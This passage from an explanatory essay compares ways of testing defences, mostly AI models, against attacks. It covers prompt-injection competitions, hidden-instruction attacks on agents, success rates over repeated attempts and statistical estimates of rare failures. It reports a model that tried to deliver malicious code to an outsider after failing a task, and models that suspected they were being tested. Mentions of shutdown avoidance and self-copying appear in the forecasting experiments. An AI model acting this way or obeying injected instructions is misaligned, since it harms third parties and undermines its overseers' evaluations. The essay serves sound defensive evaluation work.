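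AISI then built a test from its most serious case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has repeatedly failed at a cybersecurity challenge and could attack an outsider to make progress. AISI recorded how far each of eight models went, from investigating the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic also tested two of its newer models in a simulated version of one of its own incidents.

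AISI now had a stratum large enough to compare models, rather than a single alarming anecdote. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt the attack if it were easier. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 was real.

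### Are the losses just guesses?

A fair criticism is that nobody knows how much harm a missed attack would have done. SE Labs acknowledges that its own points are a matter of opinion, and it publishes the raw results so that readers can apply different weights. Weighting by volume also relies on a guess, because it assumes that every miss does the same harm.

How accurate the guess needs to be depends on the decision. In the example, the 80 targeted misses cost more in total than the 1,000 bulk misses if each targeted miss costs more than $1,250. The $1 million estimate could be nearly 800 times too high, and targeted attacks would still be the larger problem.

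A choice between two products can be much more sensitive to the estimated cost of a targeted miss. Suppose a rival product stops only 99% of bulk attacks but 30% of targeted ones. It misses about 9,000 more bulk attacks, which cost $0.9 million, and 10 fewer targeted attacks. It is the better choice only if a targeted miss costs more than about $90,000. A buyer who thinks the figure is somewhere between $20,000 and $2 million can't settle the choice by weighting misses by cost.

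The average loss per attack can also mislead. Suppose that 99 of the 100 targeted attacks would cost $10,000 each and the last would cost $99 million. The average is still about $1 million, so if the defence misses 80 attacks at random, the expected loss is about $80 million. But there is a 20% chance that the defence stops the expensive attack and the total loss is $0.8 million. Otherwise, the loss is nearly $100 million. An owner who could not survive the larger loss would probably find it more useful to know whether that one attack would get through.

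### The limits of imagination

A tester who chooses attacks by judgement can only include what someone has thought of. SE Labs replies that its staff "didn't just sit down and brainstorm" but copied past attacks quite closely. CBEST separates threat intelligence from penetration testing and uses accredited companies for both, according to Open Security Architecture's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Penetration Testing*. AV-Comparatives' grid also helps by making testers try combinations they might otherwise have skipped.

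These are good answers to the charge that testers make up their attacks, but weaker answers to the worry that testers will miss something new, because intelligence covers only attackers whom somebody has detected. The AISI incident is an awkward case for the whole approach because AISI discovered the threat by accident, in a test with another purpose, and nobody could design scenarios for it before then. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what the agents did, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

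### Small samples

Fifteen attacks are too few to measure a product's prevention rate precisely. If results are independent, a product that prevents 90% of such attacks has about a 21% chance of a perfect score and a 45% chance of scoring 13 or less, so a two-point gap between products may be luck. AV-Comparatives partly allows for this by giving every score from 13 to 15 the same award. A much larger test would be expensive because testers run the attacks by hand.

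The testers' better reply is that they are mainly looking for weaknesses. A single successful attack proves that a route is open, and AV-Comparatives gives each participating vendor enough data to confirm what its product missed. CBEST has the same purpose. A commentator in Professional Security called its tests "limited point in time assessments", but also noted that 13 of them had identified 469 successful tactics, or 36 per test. For a bank that wants to know what to fix, a list of successful tactics is more useful than a percentage. The commentator objected that defences change between tests, and wanted firms to combine outside tests with continuous checks of their own.

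Small, hard tests can also make a defence look worse than it is in everyday use. When Microsoft Office 365 once received an accuracy rating of 8%, SE Labs' *How well do email security gateways protect against targeted attacks?* explained that the test did not reflect a typical day in an average user's inbox.

### Vendors who stay out

AV-Comparatives let vendors withdraw before its 2025 test began, and published results only for those that stayed. It said that the vendors that stayed were confident in their protection and that some of those that withdrew were still improving their products. Allowing withdrawals is a reasonable way to get companies to cooperate with a difficult test, but it makes the results look better than they would for the whole market. A reader can't tell whether an absent product would have failed badly or its maker had other priorities.

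SE Labs sometimes tests products without the vendor's permission, which makes it harder for vendors to hide a bad result. It gives those vendors enough free data to check the results, and it offers partner organisations more detailed data and consultancy services. The lab has a possible conflict of interest because it advises some of the companies it grades.

Under DORA, a bank cannot opt out of testing once the regulator selects it. AI testers have no comparable power over developers in the cases above. AISI could switch off the filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because Anthropic and OpenAI treated it as a trusted partner. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could withhold that access.

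## The case for searching for the worst attack

Once a tester has chosen a likely attacker and a damaging outcome, someone still has to write the attacks. SE Labs and AV-Comparatives mostly copy earlier attacks. Real attackers can do something different, and they choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random from a list. If one attempt fails, they can change it and try again until something works. Some testers therefore use adaptive attacks to search for one that succeeds, and care less about the average result of a fixed set.

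### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers developed this approach while testing programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the program gives it the wrong label. Many researchers tested their proposed defences only with existing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that a tester constructs after the defence is complete. If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to design a new attack.

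*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to searching for the worst attack when testing a defence. It first explains why random tests are weak. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will probably look as if it never fails. An attacker who searches for the bad input may still find it. Carlini and colleagues thought that tests with non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defence, were "of very limited utility". They told testers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

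They also recommended a stricter score. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on 100 pictures. Each attack fools the program on 30 pictures, and no two attacks fool it on the same one. Judged by any single attack, the program withstands 70% of attempts. But an attacker can choose the right attack for each picture and succeed on 90 of them, so the program's score should be 10%:

score = (1/n) × Σₓ minₐ f(a(x))

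Here n is the number of pictures, a(x) is picture x after attack a, and f is 1 if the program still labels the picture correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a picture counts only if the program still labels it correctly after every attack.

Adaptive tests are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that a tester must tailor the attack to each defence and can't automate the work. AI developers have since automated at least part of it. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on its other models, partly because its latest models had reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests.

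### Why a rate per attempt misleads

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at 1% each has a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, k attempts with a chance p each give

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula assumes that the chance is the same in every scenario. A scenario combines a task with a harmful goal, such as getting a bank's email assistant to forward a file. Two systems with the same average chance can differ greatly in how much it varies between scenarios. Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of 1,000 scenarios.

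| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| When it fails | On 1% of attempts in every scenario | On every attempt in 10 scenarios, and never in the other 990 |
| Successes in 100,000 attempts | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | About 634 | 10 |
| Chance of success within 100 attempts at one scenario, picked in advance | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that a successful attack works again | 1% | 100% |

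An attacker can defeat System A by trying repeatedly, and System B by choosing the right scenario. An attacker who wants one particular file from one bank can't choose the scenario, so they will probably never get it from System B. A criminal who would accept any victim can try scenarios until one works, then repeat the attack as often as they like.

The two systems also need different fixes. If System A's owner blocks an attacker after ten failures, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%. That limit does little for System B, because the first attempt in a vulnerable scenario succeeds. Its developer has to find and fix the ten vulnerable scenarios. A tester who made only one attempt per scenario would expect ten successes from either system and could not tell which fix was needed.

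Chouldechova and colleagues produced a similar effect by sending 100 harmful prompts to two of Meta's Llama 2 models at settings that varied the randomness of the responses. The average chance of success on a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. At the more random settings, many prompts worked less often, while prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success on each try, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

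### The 2025 competition on attacking AI agents

A very large public search of this kind took place in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with sponsorship from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how it worked:

1. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a rule the agent had to follow and a harmful goal. The goals included leaking private records and taking forbidden actions.
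2. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they faced. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read.
3. They saw the agent's response at once and could revise the attack.
4. An automated judge decided whether the attack had worked, and human experts heard appeals.
5. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded speed and first successes as well as the number of successes.

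Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack the agents, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Yet participants broke all 22 models repeatedly for every type of harmful behaviour in the competition. Hidden instructions succeeded in about 27% of user sessions, compared with 6% for direct conversation.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, so a beginner would presumably do worse.

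In most scenarios of Gray Swan's follow-up competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also showed the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a longer competition would probably have found more working attacks. Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

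### Success after repeated attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one attempt. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported similar figures from the February 2026 system card for the next model, Opus 4.6. In that test, an attacker tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers that model and several competitors. The last column of the table below gives the rate the formula predicts if every attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

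| Model | First attempt | After repeated attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, without added safeguards | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker in every case, but less than the formula predicts. Real models seem to fall between System A and System B, since attacks soon succeed in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. The type of task also matters. In a coding test, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

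Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with an adaptive attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each coding scenario. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. When the model operated a graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all the successes came from one of 14 scenarios. The coding result is closer to System A, and the graphical interface result is closer to System B. The comparison is loose, because the tool had practised on older models for the coding test and on Opus 5 itself for the graphical interface test.

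The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard that checks material for hidden instructions, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rise may well be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would misjudge the safeguard's effect.

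In a mid-2026 comparison of four AI developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Gray Swan now runs a public tracker that puts many developers' models through the same test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

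### Does a successful attack matter if nobody uses it?

A search can prove that an attack exists, but not how often anyone will use it. Participants in the follow-up competition saw the agent's whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of real-world frequency. Anthropic makes the same point about its adaptive tests, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they face and risk detection with each attempt. A bank that learns that attacks succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios still doesn't know how many attacks to expect this year, so it can't calculate its expected loss. Some researchers do combine searches with estimates of probability.

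Supporters of searching reply that an attacker who finds one reliable attack can reuse it. Suppose it takes 10,000 attempts to find an attack that then works nine times out of ten. The success rate during the search was 0.01%, but it is 90% for anyone who obtains the attack afterwards. In the 2025 competition, attacks that defeated the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded for 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic notes that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. Reusing an attack this way takes almost no extra effort per victim, so the attack can be used in bulk even if finding it took months.

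However, not every attack can be reused. Most of the successful attacks in the 2025 competition were closely fitted to one model and one behaviour. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. A success against something like System A is mostly luck and would rarely happen twice. Testers can easily check whether a successful attack is reusable by running it again, perhaps 100 times, in the same scenario and in similar ones.

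The objection about frequency is also weaker for targeted attacks. If one success would cost a bank $50 million, the bank should fix the weakness whether it expects one attempt a year or 50. Frequency matters much more for an attack that costs each victim $100.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This encouraging result shows only that one attacker with a limited number of attempts found nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the developer has to show that no attack works, and the closest anyone can get to showing that is to try very hard to find one and fail.

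Old attacks are an especially poor guide. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The benchmark that replaced it is also a fixed set of attacks, and these succeeded against Opus 5 only 2% of the time within 15 attempts. The adaptive attacker, with far more attempts, still succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios.

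### Comparing the results of different searches

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many rankings of models and attack methods by success rate are unfounded. In one study they examined, the developers of a jailbreak method reported that it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a rival. But any one of 392 responses to a prompt could count as a success for their method, while the rival had only one response per prompt.

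Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of a study that had ranked 17 jailbreak methods. They sent the study's original harmful prompts to one Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model. The two teams judged success slightly differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of such methods may come from repetition.

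Even within a single competition, the success rate can vary greatly depending on which attempts are counted. Participants in Gray Swan's follow-up competition could try an attack privately before submitting it for judgment, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Mistakes by the judge, which is often another AI model, cause further trouble. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the rate that testers can expect to report is

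reported rate = tα + u(1 − α)

Suppose attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two models. For the first model, the judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second looks clearly safer. Repeated attempts can compound the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes and its mistakes are independent, a model that resists every attack still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts.

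The number of successful attacks is no better a measure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four versions they ran.

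These criticisms apply to comparisons of rates, not to a demonstration that a particular attack works, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". A ranking is more credible when the same attackers face every model under the same rules. In the follow-up competition, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. However, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, and people could move freely between models. The 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is still probably too large for these factors to explain, but a gap of the same size between two separate competitions could mean very little.

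## The case for estimating rare failures statistically

A search can show that a model sometimes fails, but the developer of a widely used model also needs to know how often it fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give about one harmful answer a day if it answers a million queries a day.

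Measuring a very low failure rate by running the model until it has failed several times soon becomes too expensive. To be confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, a tester needs at least 100 million trials, according to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) warns that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A system with 99.9% reliability fails 100 times as often as one with 99.999%, but both would probably get a perfect score on a test of 100 questions.

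A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but usually a loose one. Some researchers try to estimate the rate more precisely, either by measuring how close the model came to failing and extrapolating, or by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in normal use and then correcting for the difference.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a particular query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, p. If testers send each query once, they learn only whether the model passed, whereas the elicitation probability also tells them how close it came to failing. Extrapolation requires a graded measure like this. The method in *Risk Estimation in Differential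 Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025), which applies similar statistics to ordinary software, also cannot extrapolate from pass-or-fail results.

The highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries. One has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. The expected number of harmful answers is 0.01 from the riskiest query and 0.0001 from all the others together, so a single query accounts for 99% of the risk. A test of 1,000 queries would probably not include it. The forecaster must therefore estimate how fast the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows.

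Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and make a forecast in four steps:

1. Estimate p for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where one query in n scores at least ψ.
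4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The table shows an invented example, simplified to two points from a test of 1,000 queries. One query in 100 had an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the highest probability was one in 10,000.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
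| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries grew tenfold. A straight line in ψ means the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase. The model may have answered all 1,000 test queries safely, but the developer now has reason to expect that one query in a deployment of 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

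### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out dangerous information. They chose 19 outputs about chemical or biological weapons and similar substances, and a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. The second was the model choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question, such as seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For these questions they varied the standing instructions that a business might give the model, again using about 100,000 versions.

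They then made forecasts from small samples of these queries, mostly 100 to 1,000, and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one harmful output, they used samples of up to 500,000 by reusing queries. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the ten highest. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors. A tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

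| Quantity forecast | Average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, dangerous information | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, dangerous information | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned actions | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

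Despite the 47-fold error in the first row, 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The average difference between forecast and result was less than two percentage points, so many of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

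Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes little compute. But a different wording would satisfy a real user just as well. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 full answers per query and counted any that contained the keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is encouraging, but the largest deployment tested was 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the keyword without being very useful.

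All the forecasts depend on the ten highest-scoring test queries, so an unlucky test set can distort them. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method typically overestimates risk, but it can underestimate it if the test misses a rare type of query on which the model fails often. Suppose that one query in 5,000 triggers a separate fault that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of missing the fault. The forecast for 10,000 queries might then still be one in 460, even though the deployment would probably include a query on which the model fails half the time.

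Developers could also train a model so that its failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when a forecast from a small set of tasks holds on a larger set. The method includes a safeguard that discourages the model from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

The second method, importance sampling, requires some idea of where failures are likely. Suppose an AI agent handles requests for a company and occasionally pays the wrong supplier. Only one request in 1,000 involves a change of bank details, but the tester suspects that these requests cause most of the mistakes. The tester therefore runs 1,000 simulated requests, half of which involve a change of bank details.

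Each result then needs a weight, which is the request's share in normal use divided by its share in the test:

| Request | Share in normal use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. An ordinary random test of the same size would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any failure, and the tester would have needed 500,000 runs to expect ten. In general, for k test cases,

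estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

where p(x) is now the probability of case x in normal use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Testers can apply the same arithmetic to samples of live traffic.

The estimate is right on average, but a single test's estimate can be far off if the tester has misjudged where the failures are. One failure among the other requests would have raised the estimate from one in 50,000 to about one in 500. If such failures exist but are rare, most tests will miss them and give too low an estimate, while an occasional test will find one and give an estimate that is far too high.

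Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The finished agents seldom failed, but earlier versions had failed often during training. The researchers trained a program on those early failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, and used its predictions to choose tests for the finished agents.

| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
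|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median over five agents, and the last two give the runs needed for 95% confidence. The guided tests found a failure roughly 200 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but they sped up estimation by only 14 and 34 times. Estimation sped up less because a tester has to cover all the important weak points to estimate the rate, but needs only one to find a failure. The method also assumes that early versions fail in much the same ways as the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method will often underestimate the risk if they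 don't.

### From single words to full answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to very small language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next word or part of a word when given randomly chosen text. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

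Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the rare output. Extrapolation does not have to find an input that causes that output. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because some failures may be practically impossible to find by search. The tests used random-looking text and one-word outputs, which made it possible to check the estimates but are very different from a conversation in which a model gives harmful advice.

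In 2026, Angell and colleagues made importance sampling more practical. They altered a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, sampled its answers, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The same researchers also found that testing a single answer per request can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests. Some of that rise could come from the automated judge, because its mistakes add up over repeated tries.

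The estimated rate also depends on the judge. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million answers from a small model, and one rated 0.3% of them unsafe while the other rated 4.4% unsafe. A 15-fold disagreement about what counts as a failure can easily exceed the statistical error in an estimate.

Very low estimates are hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a probability of one in a billion. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester could not use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

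Other researchers have worked on the rarest cases, where importance sampling often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a failure lies beyond six thresholds, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold passes it, the failure's probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester can estimate each step from a modest sample, keeping the cases that pass and making new variations of them. On small models, this method was often more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation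 in Language Models*, similarly direct more of their sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, without building an unsafe version of the model.

An unsafe version can mislead testers if it fails differently from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post, describes a related method that extrapolates from mixtures of a model with a more harmful one. A commenter gave the example of a model that can insult people with either of two words. If the harmful model tends to use the first word, the extrapolation may capture only insults with that word and underestimate how often the original model insults people.

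### Accidents and attacks

These methods estimate how often a system fails on a stated mix of inputs. The estimate applies to deployment only if deployment inputs come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not study what happens when the mix changes. They hoped that past queries would represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but acknowledged that attackers may adapt to the model.

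For accidents in ordinary use, this is a reasonable hope. Nobody words a request to make the agent pay the wrong supplier, and next month's requests will probably resemble this month's. If the agent handles 100,000 requests a day, a failure rate of one in 50,000 means about two wrong payments a day. The developer can compare the loss from those payments with the cost of a fix. If people start using the agent in new ways, the developer can take a new sample and revise the estimate. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as an early warning of failures.

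Even ordinary users phrase the same request differently, and the wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk, so testers need to sample the ways people might ask.

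With such a sample, Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to closely predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both groups. Predicting the worst cases for entirely new requests would be harder.

A targeted attacker has every reason to choose requests that make the agent fail more often than past requests did. Suppose a criminal learns that the agent is weak on changes of bank details and sends only those. Even if these requests are no more deceptive than the bank-detail requests in the test, the failure rate is now 2%, or 1,000 times the estimate. If the criminal finds a wording that works every time, the rate is 100%, or 50,000 times the estimate. The model has not changed, and the estimate may still be accurate for ordinary customers.

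Testers can recalculate the rate for a specific attacker. If they kept separate results for bank-detail requests, they can report the 2% as well as the overall rate. *SCARCE* (2026) treats the share of attackers among a model's users as an adjustable number, and the estimated risk rises in proportion to it. This makes the assumed share explicit, but someone still has to supply it.

In their experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who send many queries of a certain kind and do not learn from the replies. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an attacker who keeps trying. Their model uses a beta distribution to let the chance of success vary between requests, whereas the simple formula for repeated attempts uses the same chance for every request. From 100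 samples, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

Such an estimate is useful for comparing two models or deciding how many attempts to allow before blocking a user. It does not predict the success of an attacker who spends a month studying one bank's assistant. If the test has no chance of producing that person's attack, weighting the results cannot account for it.

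One way around this comes from Wu and Hilton, who proposed it for detecting models that behave well only during tests. Testers could draw inputs from a mix so broad that every possible input has some chance of appearing, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. In principle, the mix would include the attack on the bank, but the attack's probability could be far below one in a billion, the lowest that Wu and Hilton checked. Even a correct estimate would show only that a dangerous input exists, not how likely an attack is, because the attacker would not choose inputs at random.

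A statistical estimate of rare failures could still be valuable if a search had found nothing. According to Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the main attraction of such methods is that they might detect catastrophic behaviour without finding the input that causes it. Wu and Hilton tested their version of this idea on models with no more than four layers, and it performed worse than importance sampling.

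## Whether scores on common attacks predict scores on targeted ones

Testers can collect thousands of common attacks and run them automatically, but a specialist has to build each targeted attack and often run it by hand. If products that do well against common attacks also do well against targeted ones, a large automated test is enough to choose between them. If the two scores are unrelated, a buyer who fears a targeted attack learns almost nothing from the automated test.

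Scores on common attacks could plausibly predict scores on targeted ones or fail to do so. A vendor with good analysts will probably do well in any test, and some defences, such as software that watches what a program does once it runs, work in much the same way against every attack. But after thousands of machines have encountered a file, the vendor can recognise the next copy, whereas it has no earlier sightings to draw on when an attack targets a single victim.

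A high score on common attacks doesn't guarantee an equally high score on targeted ones. In the results below, one product stopped 99.99% of common malicious files but 80% of targeted attacks. It is harder to say whether products that do better against common attacks usually also do better against targeted ones.

### Eight antivirus brands in two tests

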